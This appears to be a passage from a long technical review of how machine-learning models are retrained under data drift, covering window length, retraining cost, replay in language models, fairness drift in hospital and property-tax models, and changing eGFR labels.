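| Data | AUC with the window, compared with full history | Energy with the window, fixed schedule | Energy with the window, on detected drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze, 12 months | Same | 6.3 kJ over six months | 5.9 kJ |
| Alibaba, 2 months | 1% higher | 191.3 kJ over one month | 106.9 kJ |
| Google, 29 days | Up to 1.5% lower | 427.0 kJ over two weeks | 393.7 kJ |

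On a fixed schedule, the window used up to about 25% less energy than the full history. The researchers therefore recommend the window, even for Google, where the full history was more accurate but used 130 to 222 kJ more, depending on the set-up. That recommendation is debatable at this scale, since 222 kJ is about two-thirds of the energy needed to boil a litre of tap water. An operator who loses money on every failed job might gladly use the extra energy to get better accuracy. A 25% saving would matter much more for a large neural network.

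Retraining only on detected drift saved between 6% and 44% compared with a fixed schedule, but the savings in the table come from the best detector for each dataset, so a team that has to choose a detector beforehand can't count on them. All the detectors used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are, but they examined different inputs. The version that examined every input found no drift on Alibaba, so it never triggered retraining, and the AUC stayed at least 4% below that of the updated models. On Google, the same version was the best choice because the two alternatives signalled drift so often that they used more energy than daily retraining.

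The effect of dropping old data also depends on the type of model, as earlier work on anomaly detectors by Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues shows. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses anomalies or raises false alarms. On 67 records of Yahoo web traffic, a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal traffic scored 0.37 when frozen, 0.42 with the full history and 0.46 with a recent window. A simpler method based on the frequencies in the signal scored 0.25, 0.21 and 0.19 in the same three conditions.

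### How often to retrain

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, tested how often to retrain a model that predicts which children will need a bed. They used 409,307 emergency visits to a paediatric hospital in Perth, Australia, from July 2018 to June 2024. They reserved the first year for training and validation, then simulated five years of use under ten schedules, from weekly retraining to none. They describe the design as a rolling window, in which each retraining used visits from before the period being tested. They did not include a full-history version for comparison, so the study measures the value of updating a model but can't show whether dropping old records helps.

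The frozen model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. Its calibration deteriorated much more. The sum of the predicted probabilities for a day's patients is a forecast of the beds needed, and the average error of that forecast rose from 2.73 to 10.6 beds a day, in a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day. With weekly retraining, the AUC fell only from 0.851 to 0.838, and the bed error dropped from 2.47 to 1.78.

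| Retraining | Mean AUC over five years | Mean error (beds a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Monthly retraining did not differ significantly from weekly retraining on either measure and needed a quarter of the computation. With updates only every three years, the bed error more than doubled, but AUC alone would not have shown a problem.

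The errors do not rise smoothly as updates become rarer, probably because the timing of updates matters as well as their frequency. Conditions changed markedly in early 2022, when Western Australia had its largest wave of COVID-19. An update just after such a change helps more than several before it. Williams and colleagues collected no data on race or income, so their results can't show whether the frozen model worsened more for some groups of children than for others.

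### A rule that includes the cost of retraining

A retraining at the Perth hospital took about five minutes on four graphics processors. Elsewhere, checking and approving a new model can cost far more than the computing. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, include these costs in a single formula. Let $c$ be the cost of one retraining, $e$ the cost of one wrong prediction, $N$ the number of predictions per period and $\varepsilon_t$ the error rate in period $t$. With $R$ retrainings over $T$ periods, the total cost is

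$$cR + eN\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = eN\left(\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}.$$

Suppose the lender makes 1,000 decisions a month, a wrong decision costs 200 dollars and a retraining costs 10,000 dollars. Then $\alpha = 10{,}000/(200 \times 1{,}000) = 0.05$, so a retraining pays for itself once its reductions in the monthly error rate add up to five percentage points. Suppose also that a new model has a 10% error rate, which rises by one percentage point a month, and that the lender's current model is about to enter its second month.

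| Retrainings in six months | Error rate each month (%) | Sum | Total cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 81 | 162,000 |
| One, in month 4 | 11, 12, 13, 10, 11, 12 | 69 | 148,000 |
| Two, in months 3 and 5 | 11, 12, 10, 11, 10, 11 | 65 | 150,000 |
| Every month | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 60 | 180,000 |

Retraining once is the cheapest option. It removes 12 points of error, which is worth $24,000 to the lender, so keeping the old model would be cheaper if a retraining cost more than that.

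In practice, the lender doesn't know its future error rates. Regol and colleagues forecast them by fitting a simple regression to the error rates of past models, using when each model was trained, when it was tested and how much the inputs have recently shifted. The method then estimates the total cost with and without retraining now, and retrains if that gives the lower estimate. To be cautious, it sets each estimate high enough that, according to the forecast, the actual cost has a 95% chance of not exceeding it. Cash App, the payments service where some of the researchers work, says in its summary, *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, that a team needs only a rough estimate of $\alpha$ and some records of past performance.

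The tests covered seven datasets, including one on whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. When the retraining cost was low ($\alpha = 0.1$), the method retrained 2.5 times on average over eight periods, and its total cost was 2.24, in units of $eN$. The total was 2.47 for retraining whenever ADWIN detected a change, at its stricter setting, and 1.93 for a schedule chosen with perfect foresight. When the retraining cost was high ($\alpha = 0.9$), the method almost never retrained, and its total cost was 2.69, close to the best possible 2.68. ADWIN ignores cost, so it retrained as often as before, and its total rose to 3.27. The method had the lowest average cost on six of the seven datasets.

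In all but one of the datasets, successive batches did not overlap, so these experiments used last-batch retraining. A lender can extend the formula to the choice of data by treating cumulative and recent-window retraining as separate options with their own costs. In the example above, if using the full history lowered the error rate by 0.3 points for three months, it would save $1,800. That would not justify spending an extra $2,000 to prepare and check the older records.

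### Language models and replay

Training a large language model from scratch costs so much that developers often continue training the existing model. Training only on new text can overwrite what the model learned earlier, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Developers therefore also use old data to limit forgetting, usually by mixing some old text into each update, which is called *replay*.

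Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested how much old data to replay when updating a model. They updated a 3-billion-parameter model on 114 Common Crawl snapshots of the web in order, from May 2013 to July 2024. Every method processed 440 billion tokens in total. One used only new text, another gave half of each update to older months, and a third divided each update equally among all months so far. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, each on all the text available up to a cutoff date, with the cutoffs roughly two years apart.

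The table shows each method's loss minus that of a model trained from scratch on all the months up to July 2024. Lower is better, and a negative number means the method did better than that model. All columns except the first use test material from about the same date as the model.

| Method | Older web text | Current web text | Maths questions | Stack Overflow | PyTorch manuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
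| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.030 | 0.045 | −0.002 |
| Half old text | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.008 | 0.065 | 0.032 |
| Equal share for every month | 0.001 | 0.044 | −0.025 | 0.087 | 0.119 |
| From scratch every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | −0.028 | 0.056 | 0.057 |

On general web text, giving half of each update to old material removed most of the forgetting and only slightly worsened results on current text. Equal shares reduced forgetting slightly more, but new text then made up less than 1% of the last update, which was too little. Li and colleagues got their best overall result by combining the half-and-half mix with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) that shrank from update to update. This matched the from-scratch series on older text (−0.002 against −0.003) and beat it on current text (0.016 against 0.037), with 62% less computing. Part of its lead on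 current text came from monthly updates, since the from-scratch models could be two years out of date.

Whether replaying old text helped depended on the subject. It helped with mathematics, which changes slowly, and with NumPy, a programming library much older than PyTorch. It hurt on Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and on the manuals for PyTorch, which was first released in 2016, because the earliest snapshots predate that library. Using a single share of old text for the whole web is therefore a compromise, since different subjects need different shares.

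Developers may not need to replay as much as half. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) notes that replaying even a small fraction of old data effectively reduces forgetting. Which examples they replay may also matter. *When to Review* (2026) proposes scheduling old examples for review, much as a flashcard program does, instead of drawing them at random.

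Developers may not need to keep the old text. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), researchers taught a very small model four tasks in turn, such as adding and sorting numbers. The model forgot nothing when they mixed in examples of the earlier tasks that it had generated itself. They also found that a language model's own samples could replace its real pretraining data. A developer who has deleted old text can therefore still preserve much of what the model learned from it, including things the developer may have wanted to drop.

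### Conditions that favoured each strategy

Training on only the recent window tended to be more accurate than training on all the data when the window held many examples of the outcome. The window was more accurate for Alibaba, where about 240,000 jobs failed, but less accurate for Google, where about 9,000 did. Backblaze is an exception, because it recorded only about 3,500 disk failures and dropping old data still didn't reduce accuracy. This may be because the signs of a failing disk changed little during the year. When the two strategies are equally accurate, the window is preferable because it takes less computation.

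Training on the full history did better than training on a recent window when the window held few examples, when a model had to serve for years without an update, or when an input later disappeared. It also helped in subjects where old material stays correct. So a team that expects to retrain every month can use a shorter window than one that must wait years for approval of each new model.

These results depend on the windows the researchers chose. EMDOT always used four periods, and the energy study used half of each dataset. In Pennsylvania, the full history beat a four-month window, but a twelve-month window might have beaten both. If the full history beats a single short window, that window was too short, but the oldest records may still have made the model worse.

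## Can a model become less fair without being changed, and do updates repair it?

Most of the experiments on accuracy averaged a model's results over everyone, which can hide groups for whom the model works much worse. Even a frozen model can become less fair between groups, or fairer, as the people it scores change. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, called this *fairness drift*, meaning that performance drifts differently in different subpopulations, and listed it as a problem hospitals had no established way to handle. Two later studies tracked it over a decade of surgery and a decade of house prices, and found that updates repaired some gaps, left others unchanged and widened a few.

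### How a gap moves while the model stays fixed

The simplest cause is a change in how many people in one group repay. If a share $\pi$ of a group would repay, the lender's approval rate for that group is

$$\text{approval rate} = \pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR},$$

where TPR and FPR are the group's true-positive and false-positive rates. In the made-up example of groups A and B, the updated model had rates of 82% and 17% for group B, of whom 60% would repay. Suppose layoffs then cut B's repayment rate to 50%. The same model now approves 49.5% of the group instead of 56%, and the demographic-parity gap grows from 16 points to 22.5. The equal-opportunity gap is still 3 points, because neither group's true-positive rate has moved.

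This calculation relies on an assumption set out in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, that within each group only the proportions of good borrowers and defaulters change, while the files of each look the same as before. Under this assumption, a model that does better than chance and starts with equal approval rates will lose that equality whenever repayment rates change, unless the two groups' approval rates happen to change by exactly the same amount. Equal opportunity is preserved as long as the assumption holds. But layoffs would probably also change what a good borrower's file looks like, and then the true-positive rates would change too.

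Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, note that performance rarely decays uniformly, so some subgroups can suffer large losses while others suffer none. One reason is that the mix of people within a group changes. Suppose the lender's model approves 90% of group B's good borrowers who are salaried but only 60% of those who are self-employed. If the self-employed rise from 20% to 50% of the group's good borrowers, the group's true-positive rate falls from 84% to 75%, even though the model's approval rate for each kind of borrower stays the same.

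If group B grows from a tenth of applicants to a fifth and its members are otherwise the same, the lender's overall error rate changes but the gap between the groups doesn't. The larger share affects the gap only when the lender retrains, because group B then has more influence on the model's fit.

### Ten years of surgical predictions

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained three random forests on the operations from 2013 to predict whether, within 30 days, a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia. Race was not an input. They then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, with and without updates, and compared Black patients with white patients and women with men.

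A monitoring tool using ADWIN triggered an update when a model's calibration worsened across all patients. It triggered two updates for the mortality model, four for pneumonia and six for readmission. Each update was a *recalibration*, which adjusted the model's predicted probabilities to fit a recent window of operations but left the decision trees from 2013 unchanged. Davis and colleagues tested whether maintaining a model for the average patient also maintains fairness. They never refitted a model on the full history or on a recent window, so their study does not compare keeping old data with discarding it.

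| Model | Groups | Measure | Gap without updates | Gap with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Women and men | Accuracy | Widened | Returned almost to its initial size |
| Mortality | Women and men | Accuracy | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | Women and men | Accuracy | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia | Black and white | Accuracy | Widened | Still widened, though both groups did better |
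| Readmission | Black and white | Accuracy | Stable | Stable |
| Pneumonia | Women and men | Calibration | Narrowed | Stable, and wider than without updates |

Davis and colleagues say in their discussion section that updating partly reduced the pneumonia model's accuracy gap between women and men. Their own test showed no such effect (p = 0.73 or higher), so the table reports the test result.

The frozen pneumonia model's two gaps between women and men moved in opposite directions. The calibration gap narrowed because calibration got worse for men and held steady for women. Updating the model improved calibration for both, but more for men, so the gap ended up wider than it would have been without the update. Judged by the gap alone, the update made the model less fair even though it helped both sexes, so a hospital needs to look at each group's results as well as the difference between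 them.

Accuracy can also be a poor guide to who benefits. Only about 2% of the patients developed pneumonia, so a model's accuracy depends mostly on how often it correctly leaves patients who don't develop it unflagged. At the start, the pneumonia model was 9 points more accurate for women than for men, but its true-positive rate was 18 points lower for women. If the hospital used the model to choose patients for closer monitoring, women would be worse off despite the model's higher accuracy for them. Updating the readmission model involved a similar trade-off, since it restored overall accuracy and calibration but lowered the true-positive rate below its initial level, so the model missed more of the patients who came back.

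Davis and colleagues think men gained more from the pneumonia updates because they accounted for ten times as many cases as women. Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk for a set of patients whose true risk is 6% for men and 3% for women. With ten men for every woman, a shared correction that is right on average raises everyone's prediction to about 5.7%. The error for men falls from 1 percentage point to 0.3, while the error for women grows from 2 points to 2.7.

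The study is exploratory and tests many combinations of model, group and measure. It does not formally correct for multiple comparisons, though it uses a stricter significance threshold than usual. Few women had complications in any one quarter, and there were too few patients of other races to analyse. The overall finding of mixed results is better supported than any single row of the table.

### One valuation system in three housing markets

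*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studies a case in which an organisation replaced its whole model. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, taxes homes in proportion to the values its assessor assigns. The assessor had long valued cheap homes at a higher fraction of their sale price than expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid more tax per dollar of home value.

Liu measures this with a *price slope*, which is the slope of log(assessed value / sale price) against log(sale price). A slope of zero means the ratio of assessed value to sale price is the same at every price. At −0.46, the ratio is about 27% lower for a home that sells for twice as much as another. Some negative slope would remain even if every valuation were right, because a home that happens to sell for less than it is worth will look over-assessed. Changes in the slope are therefore more informative than its level.

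The county's old system fitted a separate linear regression for each township, and staff then adjusted values by hand without documenting how. The new system uses gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and much more detailed location data. The county revalues a third of its territory each year, so it introduced the new system in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Between revaluations, assessed values mostly stay fixed while prices change.

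The table compares the values already in force with the new ones, using the same year's sales for both.

| | Chicago, 2021 | Northern suburbs, 2022 | Southern suburbs, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price slope, existing values | −0.39 | −0.23 | −0.39 |
| Price slope, new values | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.43 |
| Average error, existing values | 35.3% | 30.5% | 36.4% |
| Average error, new values | 27.9% | 15.9% | 26.6% |

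In Chicago, the new model roughly halved the price slope. Liu's main estimate, which uses the suburbs as a comparison, is that the slope improved by 0.22 from −0.43, and the improvement lasted for the two years studied. For a home worth 200,000 dollars, that could mean about 660 dollars less tax a year, if the whole change came from lowering the valuations of cheaper homes. The old regressions had pulled valuations towards the middle of each township, and the new model was better at separating cheap homes from expensive ones.

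With only three regions to compare, the statistical evidence is less secure than one might expect from 176,567 sales. The 2021 system also included a final adjustment intended to prevent this kind of unfairness. The county later dropped the adjustment, but Chicago's 2024 values kept about seven-tenths of the improvement, so the adjustment can't explain most of it.

Before the reform, among Chicago homes that sold for the same price, those in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had lower assessments. The new system made assessments depend less on a neighbourhood's racial composition, but in doing so it raised them in those neighbourhoods relative to equally priced homes elsewhere. The estimate is imprecise.

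The northern suburbs had little to repair. When the county last revalued them in 2019, their average error was already far below Chicago's, at 17.1%, and their slope was about half as steep.

In 2017, assessments in the southern suburbs were as unfair as Chicago's, with a slope of −0.46. By 2020 the slope had moved to −0.38 while the assessed values were frozen. Cheap neighbourhoods were appreciating faster than expensive ones, so the frozen values of cheap homes became a smaller fraction of their prices. A 2020 revaluation with the county's older models improved the slope only to −0.36, and the new system brought no detectable gain in 2023.

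Part of the reason is that rising prices had already removed some of the unfairness before the update. Liu separates differences between neighbourhoods from differences between homes in the same neighbourhood. The slope between neighbourhoods went from −0.23 in 2017 to +0.05 just before the new values took effect, so there was no unfairness to cheap neighbourhoods left for a better model to correct. The new values moved the slope to −0.08, making this part of the assessment slightly less fair to cheap neighbourhoods.

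### Training up to a market peak

Two made-up homes show how an accurate update can have that effect. The last column divides the cheap home's ratio of assessed value to price by the expensive home's. A result above 1 means the cheap home's owner pays too much tax relative to the other owner.

| | Cheap home: assessed value and price (dollars) | Expensive home: assessed value and price (dollars) | Relative burden |
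|---|---|---|---|
| Old values at first | 120,000 and 100,000 | 400,000 and 400,000 | 1.20 |
| Old values after a boom | 120,000 and 150,000 | 400,000 and 480,000 | 0.96 |
| New values at the peak | 150,000 and 150,000 | 480,000 and 480,000 | 1.00 |
| New values after cheap homes slip | 150,000 and 140,000 | 480,000 and 480,000 | 1.07 |

On the day of the update, both new values are correct. When cheap homes then lose some of their gains, the owner of the cheap home pays 7% too much relative to the owner of the expensive one. If the assessor had kept the old values, the figure would have been 3%. The old values would have been far too low for both homes, but each owner's share of the tax depends on the ratio between the two values.

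In the cheapest fifth of the southern neighbourhoods, prices rose by 24% in 2021, 19% in 2022 and only 4% in 2023, when prices in the most expensive fifth rose by 6%. These are changes in yearly averages, so prices during 2023 could still have been below their level at the end of 2022. The new model valued each neighbourhood at roughly its end-of-2022 level. Neighbourhoods that had appreciated about 10 percentage points a year faster than others had assessments about 3% higher relative to their 2023 sale prices.

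In Chicago, prices in the fast-rising neighbourhoods kept rising after the 2021 update, and the same difference in past growth went with assessments about 8% lower relative to price. Since many of these neighbourhoods were cheap, this error helped the owners of cheap homes. Chicago's success therefore depended partly on what prices did after the update. Looking only at differences between neighbourhoods, Liu attributes about half of the contrast between Chicago and the southern suburbs to their slopes before the update, and half to the slopes the new values produced.

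According to the Cook County Assessor's documentation, the office trains its model on nine years of sales, so a short training window was not the cause. The office then uses the model to predict what each home would sell for on 1 January. Sale dates are among the inputs, so the model can learn the latest price level even with years of older sales in its training data. A model trained only on the latest sales would probably have followed the boom at least as closely.

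Liu also fitted a boosted-tree model and a simpler regression to the county's published data, training both on the same three years of sales. From 2019 to 2022, while southern prices kept to their trend, the two were about equally accurate. In 2023, when the trend broke, the boosted trees had an average error of 26.6% and the regression 25.9%. A flexible model may follow a recent trend more closely and so lose more accuracy when the trend ends, but the difference is small and neither was the county's own model. The training window was always the same length, so this experiment doesn't compare keeping old data with discarding it either.

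The window formula assumes that the newest records are the best guide, which is reasonable for a prediction used the next day. But an assessment stays in force for three years, and even current sales don't show where prices will go next. Revaluing the southern suburbs soon after the boom ended would probably have helped more than changing how far back the training data went.

### What a before-and-after comparison can hide

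Together, the two studies show that measuring a gap at launch is not enough, and that better overall performance doesn't reliably close it. In both, an update improved results for every group by the chosen measure but still widened a gap. In the southern suburbs, the new values had a lower average error than the existing ones in every fifth of neighbourhoods, by about 12 points in the most expensive fifth but less than 3 in the cheapest. Davis and colleagues found that updating the pneumonia model improved its calibration for both women and men, but more for men.

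A team that compares the gap before an update with the gap after it will mix the effect of the update with drift. Let $G_{\text{old}}$ and $G_{\text{new}}$ be the gaps under the old and new models, at an earlier time $t_0$ and a later time $t_1$. Then

$$G_{\text{new}}(t_1) - G_{\text{old}}(t_0) = \underbrace{G_{\text{old}}(t_1) - G_{\text{old}}(t_0)}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{G_{\text{new}}(t_1) - G_{\text{old}}(t_1)}_{\text{effect of the update}}.$$

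Changes in a price slope can be split the same way. In the southern suburbs, the slope improved by about 0.11 between the 2017 values and the 2020 values, each measured when new. Drift contributed 0.08 of that and the 2020 revaluation only 0.02; the rest is rounding. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the revaluation's effect look more than four times as large as it was.

The Cook County Assessor's *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms* (2025), a press release about a University of Chicago study, credits the reforms with saving middle- and lower-income homeowners $1.9 billion. Liu describes the study as an audit of outcomes without a counterfactual, so some of the saving may have come from price movements.

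To separate the two effects, a team has to keep the old model and run it on the same new cases as the updated one. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) found in simulated audits that chance can still produce the wrong answer. Even an accurate comparison describes only one update at one moment. An evaluator looking only at Chicago in 2021 would have concluded that the new system made assessments much fairer, while one looking only at the southern suburbs in 2023 would have concluded that it had no effect.

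## How can keeping old data harm a group?

Old records can harm a group in two ways. If the link between inputs and outcomes has changed for that group only, a model trained on a long history will fit the group's past better than its present. And if the recorded outcomes reflect past discrimination, or a definition that experts have since abandoned, the model will learn to reproduce them. Training on a shorter history may reduce either harm, but it also leaves fewer examples of small groups.

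### When one group's pattern changes

Suppose each extra year in the same job used to raise a borrower's chance of repayment by 2 percentage points in both groups, A and B. Then the firms that employ most of group B start laying off long-serving staff as readily as new ones, so job length no longer predicts repayment for B. Nothing changes for A. The lender fits one straight line to all borrowers by least squares, without using group membership as an input.

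If job lengths have the same distribution in both groups throughout, the fitted slope is an average of the groups' slopes, weighted by their numbers of records. Let $s$ be B's share of the records and $h$ the share of each group's records that predate the change. The slope is then

$$\hat\beta = 2(1-s) + 2sh = 2 - 2s(1-h).$$

The correct slope today is 2 percentage points per year of job length for A and 0 for B. If B supplies 30% of the records, the errors, in the same units, are as follows.

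| Records from before the change | Fitted slope | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Half | 1.70 | 0.30 | 1.70 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.94 | 0.06 | 1.94 |

The two errors always add up to 2, so adding old records lowers A's error by exactly as much as it raises B's. Dropping every old record still leaves B with the larger error, because the same slope is used for both groups and A has more records.

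The direction of the change also matters. If job length had once been useless for B and now worked as it does for A, old records would make the slope equally wrong for both groups. Keeping those records would reduce accuracy but would not create a gap between the groups in this error.

Yao and colleagues used simulated data to test a more complicated version of the same problem. They generated 50 periods of 5,000 records, each with 19 inputs, and changed the coefficients linking inputs to outcomes in equal steps from the first period to the last. They trained a logistic regression on recent periods, added older ones step by step, and measured AUC on the final period.

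When only one group's coefficients changed, that group's AUC fell as the training history grew, while the stable group's AUC rose. When only one group's mix of inputs changed (covariate shift), the gap between the groups stayed flat. This was partly because the simulated outcomes followed a logistic formula, which a logistic regression can learn from almost any mix of inputs. A model of the wrong shape, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, fits best where it has the most records, so covariate shift could make it worse for a group.

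They also changed the pattern for one group on each of two attributes to see how this affected people who belonged to both groups. Changes in the same direction could reduce the disparity for these people, while changes in opposite directions could enlarge it, so the effects did not simply add up.

### Twelve years of college records

For real data, Yao and colleagues used the records of 1,307,789 first-year students who entered 23 community colleges in one southern US state between 2010 and 2021. The model predicted whether a student would return to the same college the next autumn. For each college, they started with training data from 2020, added earlier years, and tested the model on the 2021 entrants.

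Adding older data made little difference to AUC at some colleges and brought a modest, steady gain at others. At the rest, AUC rose at first and then fell as the oldest years were added.

To find out why, the researchers measured concept shift without using the model's own errors. They estimated each student's chance of returning from the outcomes of the most similar students, compared these estimates between the training years and 2021, and removed the part that changes in the student mix could explain. Across all the training sets, neither kind of shift significantly predicted overall AUC. When they split the training sets into thirds by size, more concept shift was associated with lower AUC in the largest third (β = −0.54, p = .003). This result needs confirmation because they made the split after finding no significant relationship in the full sample.

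In the larger training sets, the regression also gave a positive interaction between concept shift and covariate shift. Because the regression was on AUC, this means that the two shifts together did less damage than their separate effects would imply. Yao and colleagues' simulation supports this, since AUC fell less under both shifts than under concept shift alone. They nevertheless interpret the interaction as compounded damage.

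For the fairness analysis, the researchers used the full sample. They divided students into four groups, by sex and by whether they were Black, Hispanic or American Indian, and defined the AUC gap as the difference between the highest and lowest group AUC. The gap was larger where the groups differed more in concept shift (β = 0.56, p = .002). An increase of 0.1 in that difference was associated with an increase of about 0.06 in the AUC gap. Differences in covariate shift had no detectable effect (β = 0.0055, p = .916).

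The association is probably less certain than the p-value of .002 suggests. The observations aren't independent, because the training windows overlap and each college has a single test year, during the pandemic. Short windows also make the shift estimates and the models noisier for small groups, and that noise alone could produce some of the association. But the AUC gap doesn't measure calibration, so the study could have missed a group whose members had all become 10 points less likely to return.

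The group with the most concept shift varied by college, as did the group with the lowest AUC, so a state agency couldn't protect a particular group by choosing one training window for all 23 colleges. Each college would have to compare the groups' results under several windows.

### Adding data from other hospitals

Old records, like data from another institution, enlarge the training set but may follow a different pattern. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied the effect of combining data from different institutions, using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained models to predict deaths at one hospital, then added patients from others to the training data. One addition raised AUC by 0.08, and another lowered it by 0.01.

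To choose which hospitals' data to add, the researchers trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart. The harder this was, the more similar they judged the hospitals to be. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals widened the gap in accuracy between patient groups at one hospital and narrowed it at another.

| | Hospital 443 | Hospital 199 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best- and worst-served groups, own data | 0.329 | 0.198 |
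| Gap after adding three hospitals | 0.050 | 0.448 |
| Accuracy for the worst-served group, own data | 0.583 | 0.750 |
| Accuracy for the worst-served group after adding three hospitals | 0.833 | 0.500 |

At hospital 199, overall AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.855 while accuracy for the worst-served group fell. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the fall, and the patient counts are consistent with this. The hospital had 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would include about seven. In a group of four patients, one extra mistake is enough to lower accuracy from 0.750 to 0.500.

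In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) started with data from 1,000 patients at one hospital and added data from up to 1,000 patients at another. At hospital 458, adding data from any of the other hospitals raised accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but lowered it for patients recorded as "other".

Tan and colleagues then tried some obvious rules for choosing which source of data to add to help a particular group, but none worked reliably. The rules were to add the source where the group made up the largest share of patients, the source with the most patients from the group, or the source whose patients from the group were most similar to those at the target hospital. A better guide was the *mean discrepancy*, the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will die and the share that does. When new data reduced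 the discrepancy for a minority group, the model's accuracy for that group tended to rise. Some of that relationship is arithmetic, because the discrepancy can never exceed the error rate.

A lender using this approach on old loans would keep the years that bring the predicted default rate for group B closer to its current rate. It would need enough recent outcomes from B to know that rate. Neither hospital study tested the approach on data from different years.

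### When the definition behind a label changes

In all these examples, the recorded outcome was assumed to be right. In a well-documented case from kidney medicine, the people who set the standards later rejected the formula used to produce old labels.

Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and lower values mean worse function. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) describes how an equation published in 1999 raised the estimate for Black patients by 21%, based on the unsupported claim that they had more muscle on average. A later version raised it by 16%. In 2021, a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended removing race from the calculation.

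A lasting eGFR below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease. A Black patient with an unadjusted value of 55 would have had a reported value of 64 after a 16% increase, and the file might show no disease. (The 2021 equation also changed other terms, so nobody can convert old results simply by removing the 16%.)

*Association of Estimated GFR Calculated Using Race-Free Equations With Kidney Failure* (2022) applied several equations to the same 62,011 people and reported the share with an eGFR below 60 under each, with ratios adjusted for age and sex.

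| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With race | 11% | 12% | 0.98 |
| Without race | 15% | 9% | 1.8 |

The patients' kidneys did not change between the two rows, but for a model trained on these labels, the new equation is a concept shift that moves the two groups in opposite directions. Healio's *Race-free eGFR equations may reclassify Black adults into more advanced CKD stages* (2024) reports a similar effect in US military health records. Among people with moderate to severe disease, 45.8% of Black adults moved to a more advanced stage, while 44% of a non-Black comparison group moved to a less severe one.

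Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients like those in the table, with 90% of the labels from the old equation. If the model's inputs let it distinguish the groups, its average predictions will be about 11.4% for Black patients and 11.7% for others. Under the current definition, those averages should be 15% and 9%.

### Why accuracy against old labels can't reveal the problem

Teams usually test a model on records they set aside from the same files, so the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 Black patients, 110 have kidney disease by the old definition and 150 have it by the new one, including all of the original 110. One model reproduces the old labels perfectly and another the new ones.

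| | Model that matches old labels | Model that matches new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, tested on old labels | 100% | 96% |
| Accuracy, tested on new labels | 96% | 100% |
| True-positive rate, tested on old labels | 100% | 100% |
| True-positive rate, tested on new labels | 73% | 100% |

A team that tests on old labels will choose the model that misses 40 patients, and fairness measures may not reveal the problem. Equal opportunity uses the same labels, so the model that matches them has a perfect true-positive rate for every group. Demographic parity wouldn't show the problem either, because positive rates of 11% and 12% are almost equal.

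Checking the label against a later event can help show whether the same value reflects quite different risks for different groups. At an eGFR of 60 under the equation with race, Black participants in the 2022 study developed kidney failure at 2.8 times the rate of other participants. Under the creatinine equation without race, the ratio was 1.3.

The comparison must use the risk at a given value, because AUC can miss the difference even when the outcome is sound. *Kidney function and kidney failure prediction in a large multiethnic population* (Diao, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) applied four equations to 1.9 million Israeli adults. The AUC for predicting kidney failure within five years ranged only from 0.846 to 0.862, but the share of people classified as having kidney disease ranged from 8.5% to 10.8%. The equations ranked patients in much the same order but put different people below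 the threshold.

These results don't prove that the new label is the true one. In the 2022 study, estimating kidney function without race from cystatin C, another substance in the blood, gave results similar to those of the old equation. The ratio of low eGFR was 0.95, and the ratio of kidney-failure rates at an eGFR of 60 was 3.0. In the Israeli data, the race-free US equation gave the lowest rate of kidney disease and the race-free European one gave the highest. A hospital that corrects its old labels still has to choose which definition to use.

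### Can a team correct the labels instead?

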